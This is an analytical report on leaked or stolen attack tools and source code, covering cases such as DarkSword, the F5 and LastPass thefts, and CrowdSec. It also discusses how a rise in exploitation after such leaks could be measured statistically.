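The most recent large case, which is still developing, involves DarkSword, a set of exploits for iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google and two security companies described it in March 2026. Opening a malicious web page was enough to compromise a phone. According to CyberScoop, researchers had seen DarkSword used in Ukraine, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Malaysia before it leaked. A version appeared on GitHub about a week after the companies' announcement. Android Authority's *A severe iPhone exploit is now public, and anyone can use it* (2026) cited experts who warned that using it required no special knowledge of iOS.

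By the summer at least seven unrelated operators had the leaked DarkSword kit, according to Censys' *What Is DarkSword?*. Censys, which scans the internet, found it on 27 servers and 180 web properties, mostly websites, on 30 July. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) linked a single advertising campaign to more than 480 domains and to victims or intended victims in over 47 countries. The campaign used DarkSword, an older kit called Coruna that had also leaked, and two other kits.

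In November the mobile security company iVerify reported 1.07 spyware infections for every 1,000 scans by consumers. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that criminals using Coruna or DarkSword accounted for about 75% of iVerify's detections. The true rate among all iPhone users could be much lower, because iVerify sells protection against such attacks and people who suspect an infection are probably more likely to run a scan.

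At the end of November, WhatsApp announced that it would require users with vulnerable versions of iOS to update. Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, had already warned that hackers were attacking iPhone users "on a massive scale". Neither company named the tools, but *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (The Hacker News, 2026) described kits like Coruna and DarkSword as the likely cause. As with WannaCry, patches already existed. In May, Schneier wrote in *DarkSword Malware* (2026) that readers' devices were safe if they patched regularly.

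### What a tool provides that product code does not

| Leak | First known criminal use by others | Measure of scale | What the user still had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team, July 2015 | 1 day | Six exploit kits | Bring people to a website |
| Mirai, September 2016 | About 2 weeks | 33 groups of control servers, up to 600,000 devices | Run the control servers |
| NSA tools, April 2017 | About a week | Over 400,000 computers before WannaCry | Decide what to install on victims' computers |
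| Babuk, September 2021 | Within 3 months | Nine or ten ransomware families | Break into a company first |
| DarkSword, March 2026 | Within months | At least seven operators | Bring people to a website |

In the Hacking Team, NSA and DarkSword leaks, other people had already found the flaws and written the exploits. Readers of leaked product code have to do this work themselves, and it is usually the part of an attack that requires rare skills. Mirai could spread without a software flaw because many devices still had their factory passwords.

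The ESXi ransomware families that SentinelOne counted appeared at least nine months after the Babuk leak, perhaps because Babuk left attackers the most work to do themselves, including getting into a network. There are too few cases, and their dates are too uncertain, to establish a firm relationship between how much work a leaked tool leaves to attackers and how long they take to reuse it.

Mirai and Babuk also show that the danger of a leak depends on what the program does, not just on the release of source code. Both leaks consisted of ordinary source code, which readers could change and build into their own version. A criminal could use Babuk's code to make another ransomware program, but would have little use for a modified copy of Bing.

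The leaks also differ in who suffers and who can repair the damage. Nvidia and Samsung lost code for their own products, so they could look for the flaws in it and fix them. Hacking Team's tools exploited flaws in Flash and the NSA's exploited flaws in Windows, so Adobe and Microsoft had to write the patches, and millions of other people had to install them. The owner of an attack tool also has a reason to keep the flaw unpatched for as long as possible, because the tool stops working against anyone who installs a patch.

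### The theft from FireEye

The loss of attack tools does not always lead to a visible wave of attacks. On 8 December 2020 the American security company FireEye announced that a state-sponsored group had stolen its red team tools, which its staff used to test clients' defences by imitating real attackers. FireEye (2020) did not know whether the thieves meant to use the tools or publish them, so it released hundreds of countermeasures with the announcement. These included detection rules, which describe a tool's recognisable features so that security software can spot it.

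FireEye said it had seen no sign that anyone had used the stolen tools (statement in Schneier, *FireEye Hacked*). CISA likewise said in *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020) that it had received no reports of malicious use. Both statements date from the first days after the announcement, but no report of significant abuse seems to have followed.

FireEye's quick response probably made the tools less attractive, since anyone who used them risked detection. The theft also differed from the other cases in two ways that mattered. The tools contained no zero-days, and the thieves apparently never published them, so ordinary criminals could not try them. A state group capable of breaking into FireEye presumably also had good tools of its own.

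The case helps correct for people's tendency to remember harmful leaks. Someone who judged only by WannaCry and Mirai would overestimate how often leaked attack tools cause mass harm.

### What the quiet after product leaks can rule out

The tool leaks show that public data can reveal a large rise in exploitation without a confession from the attackers or a report from each victim. F-Secure and Check Point saw the attacks on their customers' computers, Antonakakis and colleagues picked up signals from infected devices, and Censys found the attackers' websites.

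Leaked attack tools are easier to trace than leaked product code because criminals tend to reuse recognisable pieces of them. Censys, for example, found comments from the original DarkSword source in the copies it examined. An exploit based on Samsung's code would contain no such traces, but researchers would still have noticed an outbreak on the scale of WannaCry, identified the flaw behind it and had good reason to check whether the leaked code contained that flaw. Nobody appears to have reported such an outbreak after the leaks of Windows XP, Samsung or Nvidia code. The lack of reports is evidence against mass exploitation, but much weaker evidence against small, targeted attacks. Hacking Team's customers could use the Flash zero-day against selected people while Adobe had no patch, and the flaw became public only when somebody leaked Hacking Team's files.

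## Private thefts of code and internal documents: F5 and LastPass

Thieves took source code and internal documents from F5 and LastPass but did not publish them. Attackers later broke into the equipment of F5's customers, and an intruder copied the password vaults of LastPass's customers. LastPass has explained how the theft of its code and documents led to the theft of the vaults, but nobody has publicly established whether the F5 theft contributed to the later attacks on its customers.

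### What the intruders took from F5

F5's BIG-IP products sit between the internet and an organisation's servers. They distribute incoming traffic among the servers, and an optional module, Access Policy Manager (APM), decides who may log in. Someone who takes over a BIG-IP device may therefore be able to watch logins and reach the systems behind it. Unit 42's *Threat Brief* counted more than 600,000 hosts behind BIG-IP systems that were exposed to the internet.

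On 9 August 2025, F5 learned that a state-backed group had broken into its network. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US financial regulator, says the intruders had long-term access to the systems where F5 developed BIG-IP and where its engineers kept their documentation. They took parts of the BIG-IP source code and information on undisclosed vulnerabilities that F5 was still working on. Some of the stolen files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment.

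In a letter to F5, US senator Bill Cassidy cited a Bloomberg report that the intruders had been inside the company's systems since 2023. The law firm Lowenstein says the intrusion has since been attributed to a China-based espionage group.

F5 announced the theft on 15 October, after the US Department of Justice decided in September that a delay was justified. F5 released patches for 44 vulnerabilities the same day, including those in the stolen records, according to BeyondMachines, a site that summarises security news.

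Stolen records of unfixed flaws lose most of their value to a thief once the flaws are patched, roughly as stolen passwords do once they are changed. But a company can change its own passwords in a day, whereas F5 depended on thousands of customers to install its patches. The thieves also had at least 67 days between F5's discovery of the break-in and the release of the patches, and more if they had copied the records earlier. An earlier announcement would have warned customers, but it might also have prompted the thieves to use the flaws before F5 had fixed them.

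### The emergency directive and F5's assurances

CISA issued its emergency directive within hours of the announcement. It warned of what the thieves might learn from the code and, in the text that FedRAMP reproduces, called them an "imminent threat to federal networks". It said an attacker who took over an F5 device could collect the passwords and keys stored on it, move on to other systems and stay there. FedRAMP asked cloud providers to take the devices' management pages off the public internet, install the patches and disconnect any device too old to receive them. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reports that the British authorities also issued an alert and that a senior US official warned of potentially "catastrophic" break-ins.

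None of this meant that attacks had begun. The law that CISA's *ED 26-01* (2025) cites allows such an order when a threat is only "reasonably suspected".

F5 was more reassuring, saying in its filing that it knew of no undisclosed critical or remote code execution vulnerabilities, and of no attacks that used its undisclosed flaws. A week later, F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) added that the stolen material had not appeared in public or on the dark web. By then, customers had downloaded the new versions 24,000 times. F5 also said that two outside firms, NCC Group and IOActive, had supported its finding that nobody had tampered with its code.

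### A crash that became a break-in

One of the flaws F5 listed on 15 October was CVE-2025-53521, in APM. According to the original description, preserved in Rapid7's *F5 Networks* (2025), certain traffic could stop the Traffic Management Microkernel, the program that handles traffic passing through a BIG-IP device. An attacker could apparently cut off an organisation's services but not get in, and F5 scored the flaw 7.5 out of 10.

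In March 2026 F5 reclassified the flaw as remote code execution and raised its score to 9.8. New Zealand's NCSC alert, *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026), attributes the change to "new information obtained in March 2026". CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 27 March and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-53521* (2025), the public record of the flaw, shows that F5 first misclassified it as a failure to limit the use of resources, the sort of problem that makes a program run out of memory. F5 now classes it as a stack overflow, the same kind of mistake as the bitmap flaw in Internet Explorer 5. Such mistakes often show up first as crashes, as the bitmap flaw did with gta's sample picture.

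F5 also added thanks to the Dutch companies Schuberg Philis and Fox-IT and to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre for helping to investigate. This suggests that the new information came from real break-ins, at least some of them in the Netherlands.

The attackers were skilled. The Stack reported that they switched off SELinux, a protective feature of the operating system, and gained control of the management interface. Sophos' *Dissecting a PHP web server rootkit* examined malware associated with these break-ins. The malware hides a remote-control program in the device's memory, so searching the files on disk may not reveal it. A companion program infects BIG-IP upgrade files, so the attackers keep their access when the owner installs a new version.

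The October patch fixed the flaw even though F5 had misunderstood it. Customers who installed the patch promptly were safe from this flaw unless attackers had already got in. But many security teams delayed installing it because the flaw looked like a nuisance, according to SC Media. On 7 September 2026, almost 11 months after the patch, 795 vulnerable systems were still exposed to the internet, according to CybelAngel's *PoisonedRefresh is the F5 Rootkit Your File Scanner Won’t Find*.

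### Four ways the attackers could have found the flaw

Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation in F5 BIG-IP APM (CVE-2025-53521)* states that attackers "appear to have used the stolen data". The sequence of events is consistent with that claim, but also with explanations that don't involve the theft.

The thieves may have read about the flaw in F5's records. F5 found it internally, and said the October updates fixed high-severity flaws described in the stolen information. The flaw's score of 7.5 counts as high. If the thieves did read about it there, F5's assurance that it knew of no critical flaws would have been honest but wrong, because the thieves would have recognised a danger that F5 had missed. The dates leave this explanation in doubt, because F5 reserved a CVE number for the flaw on 3 October, nearly eight weeks after it discovered the intruders. Vendors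 often reserve a number long after finding a flaw, so a record may have existed earlier. But if F5 found the flaw while checking its code after the theft, the thieves could not have learned of it from the stolen records.

They could instead have found it in the stolen source code. The two kinds of material would also have been useful together. If a record described only an input that causes a crash, they could have used the code to work out how to turn the crash into control of the device.

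Someone with no access to F5's files could have compared the October patch with the previous version at any time in the more than five months before the KEV entry. The comparison would have shown what the programmers changed, so F5's description would not have misled them for long. But F5 fixed many flaws at once, so they would have had to pick this one out.

The attackers may instead have found the flaw on their own before the patch. Anyone who obtains a copy of BIG-IP can test it in private. NHS England considers it highly likely that attackers will keep exploiting flaws in devices of this type, either as zero-days or soon after the vendor discloses them.

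| Explanation | When attacks could have begun | What else would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen flaw record | After the theft | F5's logs show that the thieves copied a record of this flaw |
| Stolen source code | After the theft | The stolen files include the faulty part of APM, and the same group carried out the attacks |
| Comparison of the patch | After 15 October 2025 | Several unconnected groups began using the flaw after that date |
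| Independent discovery | At any time | The attackers had no link to the thieves and used the flaw before the patch |

The date of the first attack would be the most useful evidence of how the attackers found the flaw. An attack before 15 October would rule out their having found it by comparing patched and unpatched code, and one before the thieves reached F5's development systems would also rule out the theft as the source. A first attack in January 2026, for example, would leave every explanation open. The malware's ability to survive upgrades doesn't help date the first attack. It would be useful to someone who broke in before the patch and expected customers to install it, but also to anyone who attacked an unpatched device later.

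F5 could settle part of the question by saying when it first recorded the flaw and whether the thieves took that record. Sophos did not have enough evidence to name the attackers. If they turned out to be the group that robbed F5, the theft would become a more likely source, but a group that skilled could also have found the flaw by comparing the patched software with the earlier version. On the public evidence, the theft and patch comparison are about equally plausible explanations.

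### A second APM flaw

On 22 September 2026 F5 patched another critical flaw in APM, CVE-2026-94127. It affects devices that issue access tokens to other applications, and it too lets an attacker run programs without logging in. According to *F5 fixes actively exploited zero-day flaw in BIG-IP APM* (Constantin, 2026), attackers were exploiting the flaw before the patch came out. They therefore can't have learned of it by comparing the patched version with the old one.

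Attackers are also unlikely to have learned of the flaw from a stolen internal record. F5 said in October 2025 that it knew of no undisclosed critical flaws, and even if it had underrated the severity of this one, it had almost a year to fix it. Security NEXT's *「BIG-IP APM」に脆弱性、悪用を確認* (2026) reports that F5 found the flaw internally.

That leaves the stolen code and independent discovery. *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) lists affected versions going back to 17.1.0, which F5 released before it discovered the intruders. The flaw was therefore in BIG-IP's code when the thieves were copying it, but F5 has said only that they took "certain portions". The attacks in March had also drawn attention to APM, so other people may have started looking for flaws there. This case fits CISA's warning about stolen code better than the first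 one does, but the only evidence for a connection is that the flaw existed when the code was stolen.

### LastPass: from source code to customers' vaults

LastPass makes a password manager, which stores each customer's passwords in an encrypted file called a vault. The customer opens it with a master password that LastPass doesn't keep. In a series of notices between August 2022 and March 2023, the company described how an intruder went from its source code to backups of those vaults:

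1. In August 2022 the intruder took over a software engineer's work laptop. The engineer had already passed the login checks, so the intruder could act under the engineer's name. A person's compromised computer was decisive here.
2. Over four days the intruder copied 14 of about 200 code repositories, along with internal scripts and technical documents. These contained both design knowledge and secrets. Some passwords for development systems were readable, but the credentials for the production backups were encrypted, and the keys to decrypt them were elsewhere.
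3. Only four engineers had access to those decryption keys. The intruder broke into the home computer of one of them through a flaw in a media program and recorded what the engineer typed, including the master password to the engineer's LastPass vault at work. Design knowledge probably helped to select the target, but the attack succeeded because of one person's computer.
4. The engineer's vault held the access keys and decryption keys for the company's cloud backups. With these secrets the intruder could copy and read the backups, and needed no flaw in LastPass's software.
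5. The backups included customers' vaults. Website addresses in them were readable, but usernames, passwords and notes were encrypted under each customer's master password. What happened next depended on how easy that secret was to guess.

LastPass said in December 2022 that the intruder had used the stolen code and technical information to target the second employee. This is the clearest case in which stolen internal documents led to further harm. The intruder apparently never searched the stolen code for a vulnerability in the product, the use that people usually fear. The only software flaw in the chain was in a media program made by another company, Plex, which said it had released a fix in 2020. Anderson's model does not cover documents that help an intruder choose whose home computer to attack.

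Without the documents, the intruder might still have identified the right engineers from job titles or by deceiving staff, as Lapsus$ did, but that would have taken longer and risked more mistakes. The attack also required the keys themselves, and knowing who held them would have been useless if the engineer could not have opened the work vault from a home computer.

The company's early statements gave little sign of the danger. In September 2022 LastPass reported that the intruder was active for only four days in August and had not reached customers' data. It later established that a second intrusion had started on 12 August, the day the first ended, and lasted until 26 October. The intruder used some of the stolen information before LastPass had finished replacing its credentials. The intruder also used a real engineer's login, so the activity in the cloud storage looked like normal work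 at first.

Customers with strong master passwords were probably safe, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, even though the thief had both the encrypted files and some of the company's code. Those with weak passwords were at greater risk, because a thief with a copy of a vault can keep guessing without anyone noticing. LastPass slowed each guess by repeating a calculation, by default 100,100 times. Some older accounts still used 5,000 repetitions, so each guess at their passwords took about a twentieth of the work. Changing the master password afterwards protected the current vault but not the stolen copy.

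In September 2023 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that researchers had linked the theft of more than $35 million in cryptocurrency, from over 150 people, to recovery phrases the victims had stored in LastPass. US investigators said in a March 2025 court filing that a theft of about $150 million fitted the same pattern. LastPass replied that the police had shown it no conclusive evidence of a connection. If the researchers are right, the most serious losses came from customers' secrets, more than a year after the first theft from LastPass.

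### CrowdSec learns of a theft after four months

CrowdSec, a French security company, makes an open-source program that detects attacks on servers. Users share what they detect and receive a common blocklist of malicious internet addresses in return. The code that decides which addresses go on the list is private.

On 22 May 2026 someone copied about 170 of CrowdSec's private repositories. According to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026), the thief used the GitHub account of an employee who had just left, which CrowdSec had kept open so that he could finish some work. The company believes his laptop had been infected by tampered versions of TanStack, a set of JavaScript packages. These versions stole login tokens from developers' computers. The TanStack attack also gave someone access to a limited set of OpenAI's internal code repositories.

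CrowdSec closed the account three days after the copying, without knowing that anything had happened. The theft stayed private for almost four months, and CrowdSec learned of it only on 16 September, when the code appeared on an online forum and a French website that tracks data leaks got in touch.

The next day CrowdSec (2026) announced that no client data had leaked and that the code "cannot really harm CrowdSec", because the service's value comes from its large network of users. A day later it corrected the claim about client data. The files contained the email addresses of 83 users, which its data scientists had kept for research, and details of 51 people who had considered investing in the company in 2020.

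The code also revealed how many reports CrowdSec requires before it blocks an address. An attacker could in principle use this to get a harmless address blocked. CrowdSec said that this would still take dozens of reports from dozens of trusted users on separate networks, and that it often changes the thresholds. Because CrowdSec can replace these secret numbers, as it would a leaked password, their exposure is much less serious than that of a fixed design.

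CrowdSec found one credential in the code that an outsider could still use. It only allowed someone to publish messages to a single channel of an Amazon notification service. Someone tried it on 17 August, a month before the code became public, and gained no further access. That attempt is the only known use of the stolen material before it appeared on the forum. CrowdSec can't tell whether anyone was also studying the code, since a thief can do that offline without leaving a trace in its logs.

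## Can a rise in exploitation after a leak be measured?

Investigators can rarely rely on an admission like gta's to connect a flaw with a leak. They could instead count attacks on a product before and after its code leaked, which might reveal a rise without one. This requires an outcome to count, a baseline (the usual count before the leak) and a comparison product whose code did not leak.

### What to count

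Published vulnerabilities are the easiest outcome to count, but a product's count may rise after a leak for unrelated reasons. New CVE records overall increased by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), which runs the main US vulnerability database.

More published flaws don't necessarily mean more attacks. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a group of large, mostly American companies early access to its Mythos model for finding flaws. The companies' published vulnerabilities more than doubled relative to those of Chinese companies without access, but the number that attackers exploited showed no clear change.

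Public exploit code is a poor substitute for evidence of attacks. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploitation, found more than 14,000 exploits for flaws with 2025 CVE numbers. AI had generated some of this code, much of which didn't work or was fake. Attackers had exploited only about 1% of the 2025 CVEs by the end of that year.

The KEV catalogue comes closer to measuring exploitation. A flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy to be listed, according to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. An attempt against a honeypot, a decoy computer that records attacks, counts as exploitation, so an entry doesn't prove that anyone suffered harm. The catalogue began on 3 November 2021, after the Windows, Counter-Strike and Twitch leaks, so it provides no baseline for them.

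CISA's catalogue also has uneven coverage. Mosk combined it with VulnCheck's larger catalogue to identify exploited flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. CISA had listed 72% of those in the Glasswing companies' products but only 6% of those in Chinese companies' products. If a Chinese router maker's code leaked, CISA's catalogue might miss most of the resulting attacks.

Dates are another difficulty. As *Ties at the Top* (2026) points out, the catalogue gives the day CISA listed a flaw, not the day attacks began. For *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) collected evidence on 3,758 exploited flaws from several catalogues and other sources. For 2,401 of them, the earliest date was only that of a catalogue listing. In their first attempt, 40% of the dates recorded when exploit code was published, not when an attack took place. Correcting this reduced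 the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. Errors of this size could easily create a false rise after a leak or hide a real one.

Counts of observed zero-days are a relevant measure because the main fear about leaks is that attackers will find flaws unknown to the vendor. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, a Google report by Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. These totals cover every vendor and include only detected attacks. In 2025, 20 vendors had just one zero-day each, so a single product rarely has enough to show a trend.

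Counting malware samples worked as a way to measure exploitation after the Mirai and Nvidia signing-key leaks, but exploits based on leaked product code usually contain nothing that links them to the leak.

The time attackers take to exploit a flaw has also fallen without any leak. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's average as 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and −7 in 2025. A negative figure means exploitation began, on average, before a patch was available. Attackers would therefore appear to have sped up after a leak in 2022 even if none had read the code. This measure also leaves out flaws that nobody exploits, so it can't show whether a leak increased the number of attacks.

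The best outcome measure is probably the number of different flaws in the product that attackers exploited, taken from several catalogues and dated by first-hand detections where possible. The number of victims needs a separate estimate, since one flaw can affect a single person or a million.

### Adding a comparison product

Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) found that confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed, serious flaws rose from 71 cases to 146 in a year. If a product's code had leaked at the start of that year, someone who simply compared exploitation before and after the leak might have mistaken this general rise for an effect of the leak.

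Comparing the leaked product with a similar one that did not leak helps to remove this background rise. Suppose attackers exploited four flaws in the leaked product in the year before the leak and eight in the year after, while the count for the similar product rose from four to six. Without the leak, the first product's count would presumably also have risen to six. The leak's estimated effect is therefore two extra flaws, or a third more than expected, rather than the doubling suggested by the leaked product's figures alone. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

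The comparison relies on the assumption that the two products would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Mosk's study shows how to test this. It compared 13 Glasswing companies with 267 Chinese ones for six months before and after the launch, and found no clear difference in their trends before it. Mosk then repeated the analysis as if access had begun a year earlier and found no effect, as expected if the method works.

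For the Nvidia leak, AMD's graphics drivers might be a reasonable comparison. Windows 10 would be a bad comparison for Windows XP because they share code. The event must also not affect the comparison product, which is hard to guarantee. After Glasswing began, outside researchers who had specialised in those companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than researchers with no such focus, and more flaws in other companies' code. A leak might do the opposite and draw researchers away from the comparison product, which would make the leak's effect on discoveries look larger than it is.

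Another option is to compare the parts of a product that leaked with the parts that didn't. Both have the same vendor, many of the same users and the same process for reporting flaws. The 2004 Windows leak would suit this design, since only part of the code got out, but good records of exploitation didn't exist then. The F5 theft would suit it too if the company said which portions the thieves took.

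Some studies compare a product only with its own past. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) looked for sudden changes in the code and project activity of the encryption software OpenSSL after researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw, in 2014. It did not measure attacks. The change it studied came some time after Heartbleed, because the project first had to build a team and plan its work. Attackers also need time to read leaked code, so it isn't obvious when the "after" period should start. Someone who chooses the date by looking for a jump may pick one that happened by chance.

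Nobody appears to have published a controlled before-and-after study of exploitation following source code leaks. The closest measurement may be in Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, which examined flaws published from 2017 to 2020. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. A working exploit saves an attacker much more effort than source code does, so a source leak probably has a smaller effect on a typical flaw.

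Research on open-source software is less helpful. *A Quantitative Study of Security Bug Fixes of GitHub Repositories* (2020) cites Ransbotham's finding that attackers target open-source software more often than closed-source software. But the two kinds of software differ in many ways besides who can read the code, and a leak doesn't make defenders as free to use the code as an open licence would.

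### How large a rise would have to be

The following calculations are this report's own. Suppose attackers normally exploit an average of four flaws a year in some product, and that these cases occur independently at a steady rate. The Poisson distribution then gives the chance of seeing exactly *k* cases in a year when the average is λ:

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

Researchers commonly count a rise as real only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the product averages four exploited flaws a year, the chance of eight or more in any one year is 5.1%, just above the limit, and the chance of nine or more is 2.1%. The rise would therefore count as real only if at least nine flaws were exploited in the year after the leak.

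| True yearly average after the leak | Chance of seeing nine or more |
|---|---|
| 4 (no change) | 2% |
| 6 (up by half) | 15% |
| 8 (doubled) | 41% |
| 12 (tripled) | 84% |

If the leak doubled the true rate, the test would still miss the increase 59% of the time. Waiting longer helps only slowly. Over two years, the expected count without a leak is eight and the threshold is 14, so the test would still miss a doubled rate about 27% of the time.

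These figures are optimistic because they assume we know the baseline exactly. In practice, we would have to estimate it from a few earlier years. Exploited flaws also come in clusters. Charrier and colleagues, for example, describe attacks that chained three or more together. Clustering makes high counts more common by chance, so the threshold should be higher. Four exploited flaws a year is also a lot for one product. If attackers exploited one every two years, the threshold would be three in a year, and a doubled rate would have only an 8% chance of reaching it.

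Combining many leaks would make a rise much easier to detect. Ten products with four exploited flaws a year each would have a combined baseline of 40, and a doubling to 80 would be almost impossible to miss. A rise of a fifth would still usually go unnoticed. Mosk studied 13 very large companies, whose products together had about 6.5 newly published flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Even with that much data, Mosk could rule out a doubling but not a moderate change in either direction.

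The second calculation concerns waves of attacks, which are large enough to notice without careful counting. Suppose ten comparable leaks produced no wave. If each leak has a chance *p* of causing one, the chance that all ten pass quietly is (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%:

(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

If no wave of exploitation is seen after ten leaks, the true chance of one could still be as high as about 26% per leak, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 leaks with no wave seen. The calculation assumes that somebody would notice every wave and connect it with the leak. If people connected only half of them, the upper limit would rise to about 52%. The leaks in this report also aren't really comparable, as they range from current phone software to a game engine that people had already passed around.

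### Biases and their direction

Attackers hide their methods, which makes exploitation look rarer than it is. Charrier and colleagues think this may explain part of the recent fall in observed browser zero-days. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes intruders who used malware called Brickstorm to stay inside networks for nearly 400 days. Companies often keep logs for only 90 days, so the record of how the attackers got in was gone by the time the victims noticed. If attackers hid equally well before and after a leak, hiding would not change the measured proportional rise, though the smaller counts would make it harder to detect. But studying leaked code suits patient attackers who are good at hiding, so a leak may increase hidden attacks more than visible ones.

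Researchers have legal reasons not to admit that they read leaked code, which makes leaks look less useful for finding flaws than they are. Nobody seems to have measured how often researchers conceal this. Their silence doesn't affect a count of exploited flaws, which is the main advantage of counting over relying on people's accounts.

Publicity about a leak raises the number of recorded attacks, which exaggerates how much protection the code's secrecy had provided. A famous leak attracts people who examine the binary as well as the source, and it makes defenders look harder for attacks. Comparing the vendor with one that suffered a well-publicised break-in but lost no code could help separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the leaked code.

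Owners often rush out fixes, as F5 did. This increases the number of published vulnerabilities, so that count will exaggerate the leak's effect. It also reduces the number that attackers can use, so counting those will understate the harm that a slower vendor would have suffered. Some fixes leave no public record. Charrier and colleagues found an exploit for SonicWall's remote-access devices that used a flaw the company had quietly patched in March 2024 without a CVE number. Flaws without one can't enter the KEV catalogue.

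Old products can drop out of vulnerability records, which hides flaws and attacks. The CVE Program's *End of Life Vulnerability Assignment Process* (2020) doesn't require vendors to investigate flaws in products they no longer support. A vendor can decline to assign a CVE number, although the person who reported the flaw can appeal to another body. If a flaw affects both old and current versions, the record doesn't have to mention the old ones. A flaw found in the leaked XP code might therefore appear only as a flaw in Windows 10. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) still let each vendor specify whether it assigns numbers for unsupported products.

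Leaks also aren't random, and this can bias the result either way. A company with poor security is more likely to lose its code, and its products may also have more flaws. Comparing it with a more careful company would make the leak look more harmful than it was. A before-and-after design removes this difference if it stays constant. However, a break-in can also give thieves passwords or continuing access, and analysts may wrongly blame the leaked code for the attacks that follow. But code often becomes public only after it is old or has circulated privately, and leaks of such code make secrecy look less valuable than it would be for a new product.

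### Scoring the leaks

Without a controlled study, the evidence is a list of cases. The table covers product code and leaves out attack tools. "None known" means no public account has turned up, and several of the biases above make such accounts scarce.

People found real flaws with the help of leaked code in four of the cases, counting the earlier Counter-Strike leaks. Only the 2004 Windows leak clearly led to attacks on users before a patch was available. Harm more often came by other routes. Nvidia's signing keys and LastPass's stolen vaults led to more documented damage than any flaw found in leaked code.

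| Leak or theft | Flaw traced to the code? | Confirmed victims of such a flaw? | Harm by another route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and NT 4.0, 2004 | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Windows Research Kernel, date uncertain | Yes, by a second-hand account | Exploitation recorded, perhaps only after the patch | None known |
| Windows XP and Server 2003, 2020 | None known | None known | None known |
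| Counter-Strike, 2020 | Yes, but from earlier leaks | None known | Some servers closed as a precaution |
| Twitch, 2021 | None known | None known | Streamers' pay exposed |
| Nvidia, 2022 | None known | None known | Signed malware, including in ransomware attacks |
| Samsung, 2022 | None known | None known | Passwords and keys exposed, no misuse traced |
| Microsoft (Bing and Cortana), 2022 | None known | None known | None known |
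| LastPass, 2022 | None known | None known | Customers' vaults stolen |
| League of Legends, 2023 | None known | None known | Extortion attempt, perhaps more cheating |
| MSI, 2023 | None known | None known | Permanent firmware keys exposed, no known misuse |
| Grand Theft Auto V, 2023 | None known | None known | Cancelled plans revealed |
| F5, 2025 | Not established | Customers attacked, link to the theft unproven | Stolen flaw records may have helped attackers |
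| Claude Code, 2026 | Yes | None known | Malware posing as the leaked code |
| CrowdSec, 2026 | None known | None known | Some personal data exposed |

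## Do the most capable attackers already know?

Investigators have traced few attacks to flaws that people found in leaked product code. One possible explanation is that the most capable attackers, mainly state intelligence agencies and the companies that supply them, don't need a leak. The argument has three steps:

1. Capable attackers can find flaws in the binary, or get the source code through a licence, a theft or a private trade.
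2. They therefore already know most of what they could learn from a public leak.
3. The main effect of a leak is therefore to help weaker attackers, who could neither read the binary nor get the source.

### Government access to Windows source code

Many governments can read Windows source code with Microsoft's permission. Microsoft (2003) announced a free programme that let them review the code, see technical documents and visit Microsoft's developers. NATO and Atlas, a Russian state body that develops security systems, had already signed up. Microsoft was talking to more than 20 other countries, and let each government decide whether to reveal that it took part.

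According to The Moscow Times' *Microsoft Opens Windows for FSB*, the 2002 Russian agreement covered Windows XP and Windows 2000. A later addition covered Windows 7, Office 2010 and the database program SQL Server, and let Atlas and the FSB, Russia's security service, share their conclusions with other state bodies. Russian officials could therefore study XP's code about 18 years before it leaked. If the leaker was right that hackers had passed XP files around privately for years, some criminals had also read them before the leak.

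The Register's *Microsoft's Shared-Source defeats Trustworthy Computing*, an opinion piece written just after the 2004 leak, called secrecy "a brake on exploit development" and argued that Microsoft was weakening it by sharing code with hundreds of outsiders.

But reading code under licence is less useful than having a copy. *Microsoft Stands by Its Code* (Galli, 2004) reported that licensees had to sign non-disclosure agreements and could browse and search the code only through a secure Microsoft website. Microsoft still describes the online access as read-only, and it now includes the e-mail server Exchange. A licensee who kept to these terms could not compile the code or run other tools on it. Anyone who downloaded the 2020 torrent could do both, so even a government with a licence may have gained something from the leak.

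### What experts find without the source

The best evidence on expert attackers comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research organisation RAND. Ablon and Bogart obtained data on 207 exploits from a private group of researchers they call BUSBY. Each exploit used a flaw that had no public fix when the group found it. They thought the collection was fairly typical of what a sophisticated state might hold.

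*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports that about 60% of the flaws were in closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's. Skilled people were therefore regularly finding exploitable flaws in software whose source was not public. After finding a flaw, they needed a median of 22 days to build a working exploit.

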